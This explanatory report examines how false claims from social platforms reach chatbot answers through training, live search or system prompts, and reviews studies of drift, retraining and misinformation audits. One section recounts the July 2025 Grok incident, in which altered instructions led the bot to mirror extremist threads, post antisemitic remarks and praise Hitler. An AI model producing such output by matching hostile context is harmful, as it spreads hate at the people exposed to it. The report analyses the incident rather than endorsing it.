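# Continual training on live platform data and the spread of viral falsehoods into language models

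## How posts on a platform reach a model's answers

Continual training on live platform data means repeatedly updating a language model with new material from social networks and forums. A language model is a program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on one. Developers train it on a very large body of writing. What it can state without looking anything up comes from that writing, so it starts to go out of date when collection stops. Platform data (posts, replies and comments, with metadata such as author, time, likes and shares) is an obvious remedy, because people write about an election result or a product recall within minutes. They also post many false claims. A viral falsehood is a false claim that many accounts repeat in a short time, often before anyone has corrected it, and a model updated with current news can learn these falsehoods too.

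The worry predates today's models. In 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages.

Training is only one way a post can end up in an answer, and people who see a chatbot repeat a rumour often misidentify how it got there.

### What training changes

Developers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a run of tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then checks which token really came next and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that hold what it has learned, so that this token would have been a little more probable. For a text of T tokens, the quantity that training pushes down is

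loss = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

Suppose a rumour spreads that a town's swimming pool has closed for good, when in fact it is open. If the model gives the word "closed" a probability of 1% where it appears in a post, the word adds −log 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 50%, the word adds only about 0.7. The loss doesn't depend on whether the pool is open, so learning the rumour lowers the loss on posts that repeat it, just as learning the council's denial lowers the loss on posts that repeat the denial.

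Pretraining is next-word training on a huge collection of text. Training from scratch starts with random weights, while continual pretraining uses the same procedure but starts with an existing model's weights and adds newly collected text. Instruction tuning usually comes after pretraining and uses example requests with suitable answers to teach the model to reply to a question instead of continuing it. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which scores whole answers and makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, Elon Musk's AI company xAI built Grok 4 in roughly this order, with next-token pretraining on mathematics, code and other data, then reinforcement learning on step-by-step reasoning. All of these stages change the same weights, so the model could pick up a false claim at any of them.

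A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends. Live search gives the model access to newer information. When someone asks a question, software fetches current pages or posts and adds them to the prompt, the text the model works from when it answers. OpenAI recommends that developers use search tools to cover events after the cutoff. Fetching a post this way does not change the model's weights.

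"Belief" needs a definition too, since it is convenient and slightly misleading. Here it means a model's measurable tendency to prefer or assert one version of a fact over another, with no claim that the model has a mind. Take the pool again. Switch search off, leave the pool out of the instructions, and ask in twenty different wordings whether people can still swim there. A model that answers "no, it has closed" in eighteen of them believes, in this sense, that the pool has closed. (The experiments on exposure to false claims use a more exact formula.)

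### Three routes to the same wrong answer

If a chatbot says that the pool closed last month, the user can't tell from the reply where the rumour came from. It may have been in the training text, in which case it is stored in the model's weights. Or live search may have fetched it from yesterday's most popular post, with nothing about the pool in the weights. The operator, the company that runs the chatbot, may also have instructed the model to go along with the thread it is replying in, so that it repeats the rumour when the thread is full of it. Operators put such standing instructions in a system prompt, which comes before every conversation.

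Someone with developer access can often tell whether an error comes from the model's weights or from another route, using two checks that ordinary users on a social platform can't run. xAI states in its documentation that Grok has no access to real-time events unless the developer enables web search or X search, so an error that persists with search off and a bare prompt must come from the weights. The company also offers dated versions of its models, which it promises not to update. If a dated version's answer changes from one day to the next, beyond the usual random variation, something other than the weights has changed.

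Timing is a cruder test, but anyone can apply it. A post can reach an answer within hours through search or through the thread. It can reach an answer through the weights only after a training run and the release of the new model. A chatbot that repeats a two-hour-old rumour almost certainly did not learn it in training.

The routes also interact. A model may retrieve a false post but still answer correctly because the true version is more strongly encoded in its weights, or it may retrieve a correction and still repeat the falsehood. Audits that put news questions to finished chatbots measure the combined effect of these routes, so a bad score alone does not show that the training data is at fault. Identifying the route matters most for repair, because deleting the post fixes errors that come through search and rewriting the instructions fixes those that come from the system prompt, but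 neither removes a falsehood learned in training.

### The Grok incident of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers users from its own account on X (formerly Twitter), posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had bought X that March for $33 billion, and The New Arab reported that the deal let it integrate the platform's data with the chatbot's development. It was therefore natural to suspect that Grok had learned this behaviour from posts in its training text. xAI did little to dispel that suspicion in its first statement, on 9 July, in which, CBS News reported, it credited X's users with helping it to "update the model where training could be improved".

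A few days later xAI gave a different account. In a statement quoted at length in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company attributed the behavior to "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", independent of the underlying language model. xAI wrote that for 16 hours deprecated code had made the bot "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. It blamed particular instructions, among them one to "reply to the post just like a human" and another saying that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, xAI said the instructions were present because of an "unintended action". The Decoder's summary is that Grok mirrored the tone and context of the posts around it as a result.

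On this account, the posts reached Grok through its prompt. When a user tagged Grok in a thread, the model received the thread along with instructions that pushed it to match the thread, so it gave extremist replies in extremist threads.

xAI had an obvious interest in an explanation that spared its model, and outsiders could not inspect the code. Still, the timing fits. A fault that lasts 16 hours looks like a software change, and it is hard to see how a company would train a false or hateful tendency into a large model and take it out again in that time. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, spread the blame more widely. Over the 4 July weekend xAI had already changed Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and Czopek judged that Grok's training and the material it aggregates had both probably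 contributed.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. xAI was explaining why the behaviour changed on a particular day, which leaves open how much the weights contributed. Instructions can only draw out text that the weights make fairly probable, and another model given the same thread and instructions might have refused. Only xAI was in a position to settle the question by running those threads through the same weights with and without the old code, and then through different weights.

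The fix was also a change to Grok's instructions. The Decoder reported that the new system prompt directed Grok to trust its own "knowledge and values" and to assume bias both in the media and on X.

Grok 4 came out that same week, and The New Arab described it as unrelated to the faulty update. Willison (2025) soon documented an example of the search route, in which Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts before it answered. Musk's views could therefore reach the reply even if none of his posts had been in the training text.

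### Who trains on posts

X once told users that Grok "has not been pre-trained on X data", according to Thurrott, but it later began using public posts by default for training and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The Swiss data protection authority, FDPIC, looked into the practice and found that X complied with Swiss law because it had offered an opt-out since 16 July 2024.

X's current help pages say it may share public posts, their engagement and repost data, public profiles, public audio conversations and users' exchanges with Grok with xAI "to train and fine-tune Grok and other generative AI models". Users can opt out or make their accounts private. The same page describes Grok's live search of public posts separately, so X treats training and search as different uses of a post. X's privacy policy, in force since 15 January 2026 and recorded by ConductAtlas, also permits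 training on collected and publicly available information. These terms allow X posts to be used in Grok's training but don't specify how much data is used or when.

Only the outlines of other companies' arrangements are public. Meta acknowledged in September 2024 that it had used public Facebook posts for AI, according to Fortune (2024). Reddit has a licensing deal with Google and sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic's crawlers had accessed its site more than 100,000 times since July 2024, according to a Verge story carried by thevergetoday.pages.dev. A 2024 policy change at X, which Fortune (2024) compared to Reddit's licensing, let outside "collaborators" train on user data unless users object, while X's 2025 developer agreement forbids everyone else to train large models on posts. A falsehood that spreads on one platform can therefore enter the training text of several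 companies' models.

### Do new posts enter Grok's weights every week?

Grok 4.20, which xAI released as a public beta on 17 February 2026, gave rise to the idea that models train continually on live platform posts. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reported that Musk had confirmed weekly upgrades, and described the model as "a living system" with a "Rapid Learning Architecture". But a weekly upgrade could be, for example, new instructions, better search software, or tuning on the answers that users marked with a thumbs up or down. The official notes for the second beta, as summarized by AIGazine, listed better instruction following, fewer false descriptions of the model's own abilities, cleaner mathematical typesetting and more reliable image handling, but not fresh knowledge of events.

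xAI also offered developers versions of Grok 4.20 with "0309" in their names, as Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs Release Notes* (2026) recorded. Under the company's rule for dated versions, those stay fixed. That does not rule out a changing version inside the consumer app, but the cutoffs that xAI publishes have moved in jumps, from one model to the next.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | In use by | Gap |
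|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | 9 July 2025 | about eight months |
| Grok 4.6 | 1 February 2026 | 21 August 2026 | under seven months |
| Grok 4.7 | May 2026 | 21 September 2026 | about four months |

An earlier edition of xAI's documentation (2026) gives the cutoff for Grok 4.6. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the launch date of Grok 4.7 (xAI is now part of Musk's SpaceX). Grok 4.7 was still the current model in early December 2026. Its successor, Grok 4.8, had finished pretraining and entered reinforcement learning by 10 November, according to *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (EconoTimes, 2026). Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, found only a rumour of a launch on 9 December.

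Musk's description of the process also does not suggest that Grok is trained on new posts every week. In June 2026 Musk promised a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Grok 4.5 did get supplemental training on top of an existing model, which is close to continual pretraining, but the added data Musk named came from the coding assistant Cursor. IANS also reported that a smaller model was then handling Grok's work on X. The published cutoffs are for the models xAI sells to developers, and the model that replies to posts may have a different cutoff.

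Two statements suggest otherwise. Grok 4's system prompt, which Mintlify reproduces, contained the line "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff", although the model's documented cutoff was November 2024. The line is an instruction, so a model repeating it to a user is not evidence about the weights. X's help page is harder to dismiss. It warns that a model already in service may go on learning from everyday use, even if a user has opted out. X gives its recommendation feature as an example but does not specify whether such learning changes any weights or only adjusts what each user sees.

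No public evidence shows that new posts enter Grok's weights each week. The documented pattern is that new models come out at least a month apart. Each is trained on text that is already some months old at launch and uses live search for anything newer.

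## How fast models go out of date and what retraining recovers

Each Grok model in the table above came into use four to eight months after its training data ended. Whether that gap justifies retraining depends on how quickly the model's answers go out of date and how much of the lost accuracy retraining recovers. Retraining can also make a model fail on questions it used to answer correctly, and studies disagree about how serious this problem is.

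### Measuring drift

Temporal drift is the growing mismatch between what a model learned and how the world and language now are. The simplest way to measure it is to have the model predict each token of text written after its training cutoff, then raise e to the power of the loss described in the previous section. The result is called perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) tested a model on articles from the two years after its training text ended. Its perplexity was up to 16% higher than that of a model trained on an equal amount of text that included those years. In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) found that perplexity on new tweets rose by almost 10% within a year.

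Perplexity averages over every token, so it rises when people start writing differently as well as when the news contains facts missing from the model's training text. Questions about dated events test factual knowledge more directly. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) introduces Daily Oracle, a test that turns each day's news into such questions. Software picks six articles a day from outlets such as CNN and NPR. A language model summarizes what is new in each article and writes two true/false and two multiple-choice questions, and a further pass removes those that a reader could have answered before the article appeared. The questions are phrased as forecasts, such as which streaming service a certain horror film will be available on by May 2024. If a model's training text runs past that date, it may contain the answer, while an older model has to guess.

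Dai and colleagues tested eight models of that period on 31,510 of these questions, covering 2020 to 2024. Average accuracy fell from 64.68% to 50.74% on true/false questions, where chance is 50%, and from 58.30% to 51.69% on multiple choice, where chance is 25%. GPT-4, with a cutoff of April 2023, correctly answered 70.6% of the multiple-choice questions about 2021 and 51.6% of those about 2024. The true/false average makes the models look a little worse than they were, because a refusal to predict counted as a wrong answer and two of the models refused often.

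For several models, accuracy was already slipping before the cutoff and then fell faster. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, found a smoother decline with 721 questions about clinical guidelines that had changed. Across 14 models, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the newest guideline became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and an outdated one 15% of the time. They suggest this happens because an old guideline has had years to collect citations, while a new one appears in few documents. If that is right, a model's cutoff date overstates how current its knowledge is, because its training data contains little about the last months before that date.

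A model can also learn of a change and still give the old answer. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, and Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, tested 67 models on the change. At least 20 had learned of the reform, yet 14 of those gave only the new province for at most 11% of plain questions about old addresses. Adding only a date to the question produced the new answer, in some models every time. So a bad score on undated questions doesn't prove that the new fact is missing from the weights. The model may have learned it but still give the older version because that appears in far more text. The same may happen when the newer version corrects a rumour.

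### One update, step by step

Most of the numbers on the choices involved in a continual pretraining update come from two studies. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, updated models month by month through eleven years of web crawls. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six existing open models on text from after their cutoffs. All of these are research-scale models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and nobody has published comparable experiments on a leading chatbot.

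Retraining can teach a model only what the new text contains. *TemporalWiki* (2022) reports that training only on the new and changed parts of Wikipedia taught a model the updates better than training on the whole encyclopedia again, with one-twelfth of the computation.

Next comes the share of replay, meaning older training text that the developer mixes in to limit forgetting. Li and colleagues give each month a fixed budget of B tokens. In month t, a share α of the budget goes to the new crawl, and the earlier months split the rest equally:

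new month: α · B tokens
each earlier month: (1 − α) · B / (t − 1) tokens

With α at one half, the 101st month's update uses half its training budget on new text and splits the rest evenly across the previous hundred months, at 0.5% each. The model forgets earlier material if it replays too little old text, and barely learns new material if it replays too much. If every month gets an equal share, the newest crawl gets less than 1% of the budget by the last round.

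A fixed share is the crude version. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, watch which sources the model is forgetting during the run and replay more of those, which worked as well as or better than carefully tuned fixed shares. *When to Review* (2026) schedules single texts, bringing back sooner the ones the model now predicts badly. What the replayed text contains matters as well as how much there is of it: *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found less forgetting, at the same share, when the replayed text covered a wider range of facts. A developer without the original training text can even have the old model write some. In a toy experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), with a model of only 2 million weights, such self-generated replay removed forgetting entirely. (Whether replay can also correct a false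 belief is a separate question, for a later section.)

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. It usually climbs from zero to a peak over the first few hundred steps and then declines, and the peak matters most. Li and colleagues got the best results on new text with a peak of 0.0001, a thirtieth of the rate in the original training. A peak ten times higher hurt performance on text from both old and new months, while a lower one preserved performance on old text but reduced it on new text. They also tried lowering the peak from one update to the next, so that later updates change the model less.

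Öncel and colleagues recommend a learning rate of about 0.00003 when the aim is to teach a model recent facts. That figure comes from tests of a single model, Gemma-3-1B, and their results suggest that it doesn't work well for other models. OLMo2-1B, trained at nearly the same rate, scored slightly lower than before the update, but it improved clearly at a rate about 26 times lower.

The developer then decides which weights to train. Full training changes all of them, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small add-on to each layer, the product of two narrow matrices. The width of these matrices, called the rank, limits how much the update can store. Öncel and colleagues compared the two methods using Macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights each possible answer equally, so that a model can't do well by always answering "yes". On questions from after its cutoff, Llama-3.2-3B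 scored 0.484 before the update and 0.540 after full training. With LoRA it reached 0.525 at rank 128 and 0.534 at rank 256. LoRA saved memory but no time. It is useful in practice because it keeps the old weights intact, so an operator can remove a bad update.

Öncel and colleagues updated two models, then gave the updated and non-updated versions identical instruction tuning. The updated versions kept their gains. OLMo2-7B answered 53% of the news questions correctly with the update and 48% without it. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers improved OLMo2-7B slightly more and slightly hurt Llama-3.1-8B. An operator who does instruction tuning after updating has to repeat it after every update.

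### A decade of monthly crawls

Li and colleagues used 114 monthly crawls, dated May 2013 to July 2024, from Common Crawl, an open archive of the web. The crawls provided 2.9 trillion tokens for possible use in training, and each run used 220 or 440 billion of them. In more than 150 runs, they trained models of 1 and 3 billion weights on the first month, then updated them once for each of the 113 later months, in order. They compared the results with a model of the same size trained from scratch on all the months together.

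Without replay, the 3-billion-weight models in the longer runs had about 1% better perplexity than the yardstick on the month they had just trained on, but about 8.5% worse perplexity on older months. Gentler learning-rate schedules and penalties for changing important weights both reduced this forgetting, but neither came close to eliminating it. With replay, where half of each update came from older crawls, and a peak learning rate that fell from month to month, the models matched the yardstick on older months and lost less than 2% on the newest one.

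Li and colleagues compared the computation needed for continual training and for retraining from scratch. They trained seven models from scratch, one for roughly every two years of data, on a total of 1.16 trillion tokens. The best continual recipe used 440 billion tokens, or 2.6 times less computation. It matched the retrained models on older web text and beat them on current text.

Part of that win comes from the design of the comparison. A model that is replaced every two years is out of date for most of that time, whereas the continual model is never more than a month behind. The continual model had also seen more text by the end, since even the last of the seven retrained models trained on only 220 billion tokens. When Li and colleagues limited the continual model to 220 billion as well, it did worse than the retrained series on both old and current text. The saving is real, but it comes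 from reusing one long training run, since models trained from scratch still learned more per token. The last retrained model also scored slightly higher on a set of 22 standard ability tests, 50.6 to 49.3.

Replay was essential on general web text but sometimes hurt elsewhere. It made models worse at predicting the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, because much of the replayed text predates the library, but it helped with the documentation of NumPy, a much older library. On Wikipedia passages full of names, models trained without replay did about as well as the others, even when the passages hadn't changed for years. Li and colleagues suspect that later crawls repeat the same facts, and that much of what their models forgot was things like old page formatting.

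### Six models after one update

Öncel and colleagues studied a situation closer to an operator's, in which someone updates a finished open model once. They used six models with between 1 and 8 billion weights. The new text came from FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages filtered for educational value, and they did not deliberately mix in earlier training data.

Retraining raised Macro-F1 on Daily Oracle by an average of 0.043 for questions from after the cutoff and 0.027 for questions from before it, where earlier work would predict losses. Five of the six models improved on each set. Across thirteen general benchmarks, every model's average stayed within 0.01 of its starting point. In two of the three models tested, a strict selection of 6 billion tokens worked as well as a looser one of 40 billion, while OLMo2-1B gained slightly more from the larger set. Scores levelled off within the first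 third of training.

These gains are small, and they may not consist mainly of new facts. As a check, Öncel and colleagues wrote more questions from pages that appeared after their last training crawl, so the training text could not have contained the answers. The models improved on those too, by 0.028 on average, or roughly two thirds of the original gain. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that the models did more than memorize articles. Some of what an update recovers must therefore be more general, perhaps familiarity with current names and topics, or greater skill at answering this kind of question.

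The averages also hide a great deal of traffic in both directions. Öncel and colleagues counted the questions that each model got wrong before the update and right afterwards, and those that went the other way. These are the figures for events from before the cutoff, as percentages of all questions of each type:

| Model | True/false: gained | Lost | Net | Multiple choice: gained | Lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
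| OLMo2-7B | 26.0 | 9.3 | +16.7 | 7.8 | 5.7 | +2.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20.7 | 13.1 | +7.7 | 2.9 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| OLMo2-1B | 20.0 | 12.3 | +7.7 | 15.1 | 11.7 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 10.4 | +3.0 | 8.2 | 10.8 | −2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 | 8.5 | −0.3 | 4.8 | 3.7 | +1.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.7 | 10.2 | −2.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | +0.2 |

Retraining raised OLMo2-1B's multiple-choice score by 3.4 points, but the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 11.7% of the questions. Across all training runs, models lost roughly six right answers for every ten they gained, and no learning rate or LoRA setting avoided this tradeoff.

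Some answers are lost through guessing rather than forgetting. A model that guesses on a true/false question is right half the time, and its guess can change after an update. The exact sizes are also uncertain, because accuracy figures elsewhere in the study show OLMo2-7B rising by about 7 points on the older true/false questions, not 16.7. Even with a generous allowance for luck, the losses are too common to ignore, and they complicate any search for falsehoods in an updated model. If a model begins to get a fact wrong after training on a month of posts, it may have learned a rumour or just lost the fact. Telling these apart requires a matched control, which is a model trained in the same way without the false claim.

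### Why the two studies disagree about forgetting

Li and colleagues saw heavy forgetting without replay, but Öncel and colleagues, who also added no replay, saw older knowledge improve on average. They attribute this to Common Crawl revisiting pages. Only 30 to 40% of the web addresses in the crawls they used were new, so the rest of each crawl was in effect replay. When they updated Llama-3.2-3B three times in a row, each time on half a year of text, its score on questions from before 2024 barely changed, going from 0.536 to 0.535.

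Experiments on unrelated tasks fit this explanation. In *FOREVER*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 15 such language tasks, one after another. With plain training, its final average score across all the tasks was 8.2, compared with 48.2 for a model that learned them together. Mixing in 2% of the old examples raised the score to 34.6.

But overlap can't be the full explanation, because the crawls in *TiC-LM* overlap too. Li and colleagues removed duplicate pages only within each month, and their models still forgot.

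The amount of new text probably explains much of the difference. Öncel and colleagues added 6 billion tokens to models that had already seen at least 2 trillion, an increase of 0.3% at most. In the longer *TiC-LM* runs, the updates contained three times as much text as the initial training, spread over 113 rounds and eleven years in which the web changed a good deal. The tests also differ, since perplexity on old web pages depends on outdated phrasing and scores on questions about news events don't. Forgetting was mild on the Wikipedia passages, the *TiC-LM* test closest to a test of facts, so the two studies disagree less than their main results suggest. The educational filter may matter too, since explanatory pages tend to restate settled knowledge more than general web text does.

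### From web pages to posts

None of this research tested platform data, so what follows is inference, but there are reasons to expect a feed of posts to give worse results. A crawler that returns to a website finds most of last year's pages still there, so each new crawl replays older material. A collector that takes only this week's posts gets almost nothing from last year and loses that replay. Feeds do contain plenty of repetition, but the copies and reposts are of whatever is spreading now. They increase the model's exposure to current claims, true or false, and do nothing to preserve older knowledge. Few posts would pass a filter for educational pages either, and popular posts have other problems that bear on the choice of sources. An operator who trains on posts should therefore add replay deliberately and not count on the mild results seen with web crawls.

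The most direct evidence is more reassuring than this argument. Loureiro and colleagues updated a model every three months through 2020 and 2021, each time on 4.2 million new tweets, without replaying old ones. After eight updates, it predicted tweets from early 2020 slightly better than the version from that time had. A model trained on both years' tweets at once did about 3% better on those early tweets, so updating in stages did lose some performance, but Loureiro and colleagues saw no meaningful catastrophic forgetting.

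An operator would need more evidence than that result provides. The model fills in missing words and can't hold a conversation. Loureiro and colleagues tested for forgetting by measuring perplexity on other tweets, so it is unknown whether the model lost facts from outside Twitter. They also excluded retweets, near-duplicates and everything from the most active 1% of accounts, which removed most of what makes a claim viral.

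Other work on tweets suggests that perplexity is a poor guide here. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) describes two small models trained on their data in order, month by month. The model that predicted news text kept improving on every year, old or new. The other, which classified tweets by political affiliation, performed best on each year when training reached that year's last month, then got worse on it as training continued.

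Training on new posts may not recover much of the performance lost to drift, which can happen quickly on a platform. *The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises* (2021) found that classifiers trained only on the earlier tweets about an emergency lost 4 to 6.5 points of F1, a measure of accuracy. In *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024) tested models on five Twitter tasks. Performance fell over time in recognizing names, identifying whom a name refers to and detecting hate speech, but barely fell in sorting tweets by topic or sentiment. They then gave the models further pretraining on tweets from the test period, which should have helped if the problem were a lack of recent text, but the models handled the change no better.

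## Looking up recent posts instead of training on them

A retrained model starts going out of date as soon as its new training text ends. The main alternative is live search, which doesn't change the model's weights. An operator choosing between them has to consider how quickly each picks up news, what it costs, whether users can see where an answer came from, and how easily someone can remove a false item.

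Search gives a model access to recent news far sooner than training does. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a two-week test in February 2026. Each day the researchers generated 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports, in six regional services, and put them to six commercial chatbots. The questions covered details such as exact figures and named sources. Although the news was too recent to be in any model's weights, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly and Grok 4 answered 95.0%. Accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when the chatbots answered without a list of options.

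The costs are harder to compare because an update costs the same however many questions the model answers, while search adds the cost of a lookup and a longer prompt to every question. If an update costs U and search adds s to each question, search is cheaper until the model has answered U/s questions. A busy service could pass that point, but it would still need search, since even weekly updates would miss this morning's news.

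Search can also show its sources, although the links are less reliable than they look. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and found all of them bad at citing news. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis had found that the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews failed to support about 11% of the claims beside them. Users can still discover the problem by following a bad link, whereas an answer from the model's weights gives them no link to check.

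The difference matters most when a source turns out to be false. An operator can block a page so that the next search won't return it, but can't remove a claim from a model's weights in the same way. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language models Know which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three offline models about 161 high-profile retracted papers. Depending on the model, 82% to 88% of the answers were that the paper had not been retracted. The training text may well have contained some of the retraction notices, but it probably contained far more text written as if the papers were sound.

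### Four audits of chatbots on the news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests about ten leading chatbots on ten false claims that are spreading online. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes the three styles of prompt NewsGuard uses: a neutral question, a leading one that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious one meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), chatbots repeated the false claim in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

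NewsGuard blames live search, saying that chatbots that used to decline questions about the news now search for an answer and rely on unreliable pages and posts. The Decoder reproduced an example in which Perplexity presented a Russian fabrication about the speaker of Moldova's parliament as fact, citing social media posts.

The explanation is plausible, but the headline figure exaggerates the decline. If declining to answer counts as a failure, the chatbots' failure rate fell from 49% to 35%, as NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged in its press release. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%, which is well short of doubling. The monthly figures also fluctuate. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the rate of repeated falsehoods at 20%, a month before the 35% result. Chatbots are unlikely to have become that much worse in a month, so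 the new set of ten claims probably explains much of the increase. Results for a single chatbot are even less reliable, because each one receives only 30 prompts. Gemini's rise from 7% to 17% over the year amounts to three more false answers.

The rate was just over 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard repeated the audit in May with the same number of claims and chatbots, but did not put the overall rate on its public page. In a narrower test in August, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reported.

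NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells reliability ratings and supplies data for chatbot safeguards, and it tested its own products as the remedy in *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection*.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has used a different method since February 2026. Its reporters ask several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact-check of it, and again afterwards. In the first five months they found 39 major errors, many of them about pictures and video. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real, and all three corrected themselves after the fact-check appeared. Two Gemini models continued to describe a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as genuine, while Grok and a third Gemini model got it right after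 publication, using Full Fact's article. Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

The most favourable result came in August 2026 from the American broadcaster NPR, working with NewsGuard. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025, and tested six chatbots and four search engines on them. Abu-Fadel reported that the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. The search engines failed to challenge it on 18 of 120 results pages, or 15%. AI summaries at the top of the results failed more often than the ordinary links, and Bing's summaries failed on most of the questions where they appeared.

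In the Stanford study, the chatbots did much worse when the question contained a mistake. For four days, the researchers altered one detail in each of their questions about the US and Canada, for example by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on the normal questions, but on the altered ones Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%.

### Why the error rates differ

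Audit results depend heavily on how the auditors choose their questions. A question drawn from a BBC article has a reliable answer that search can find, whereas NewsGuard picks claims because they are false and circulating. Even in the Stanford study, the main difficulty was finding the right page, with more than 70% of errors arising because the chatbot found nothing relevant or answered from a different article on the same subject. Accuracy on Hindi questions was 79.3%, compared with at least 88.9% for every other regional service, and the chatbots often answered them from English pages.

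The age of a claim probably matters too. Full Fact asks its first question before it publishes its own correction, while some of the stories in the NPR test had been around for months. Abu-Fadel also described research by Morgan Wack and others, in which models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had addressed. Fact-checkers may choose stories that are easier to refute, so their articles may not explain the whole gap.

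Reputable outlets can also spread falsehoods. In 2025 NewsGuard found that chatbots had repeated a false story about a Chinese military cargo plane flying to Iran, partly because *The Telegraph* and News.com.au had published it. Blocking disreputable sites would not have kept that story out. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on thousands of political claims and concluded that they need selected fact-checking material in the prompt, even if they can reason at length and search the web.

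Leading questions raise the error rate, but they can't explain the whole difference between audits. One of NPR's questions asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. That is as leading as anything in NewsGuard's description of its method, yet every chatbot caught the false premise. The Stanford questions changed a small detail in a true story, which is harder to notice than prominent propaganda.

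The audits also test different products. Full Fact tested its models through developer interfaces. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when it tried them. OpenAI objected that the test did not reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience and that the prompts linked to posts instead of including the pictures. Both companies have an interest in making these objections, but the distinction is real, because a developer interface may have different search settings and instructions from the app.

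Scoring varies just as much. NPR counted a search page as a failure only if all its relevant links were false. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported on a Forum AI study that looked for any factual error and found at least one in nearly 36% of answers about elections. A fall from 36% to 7% is not evidence of progress when the figures come from tests with such different rules.

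### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open language model, reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, argued that such volume could get Russian narratives into language models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false stories 33.55% of the time, debunked them 48.22% of the time and otherwise gave no answer, according to infoDOCKET's *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

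Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found far less. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, in four sessions in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

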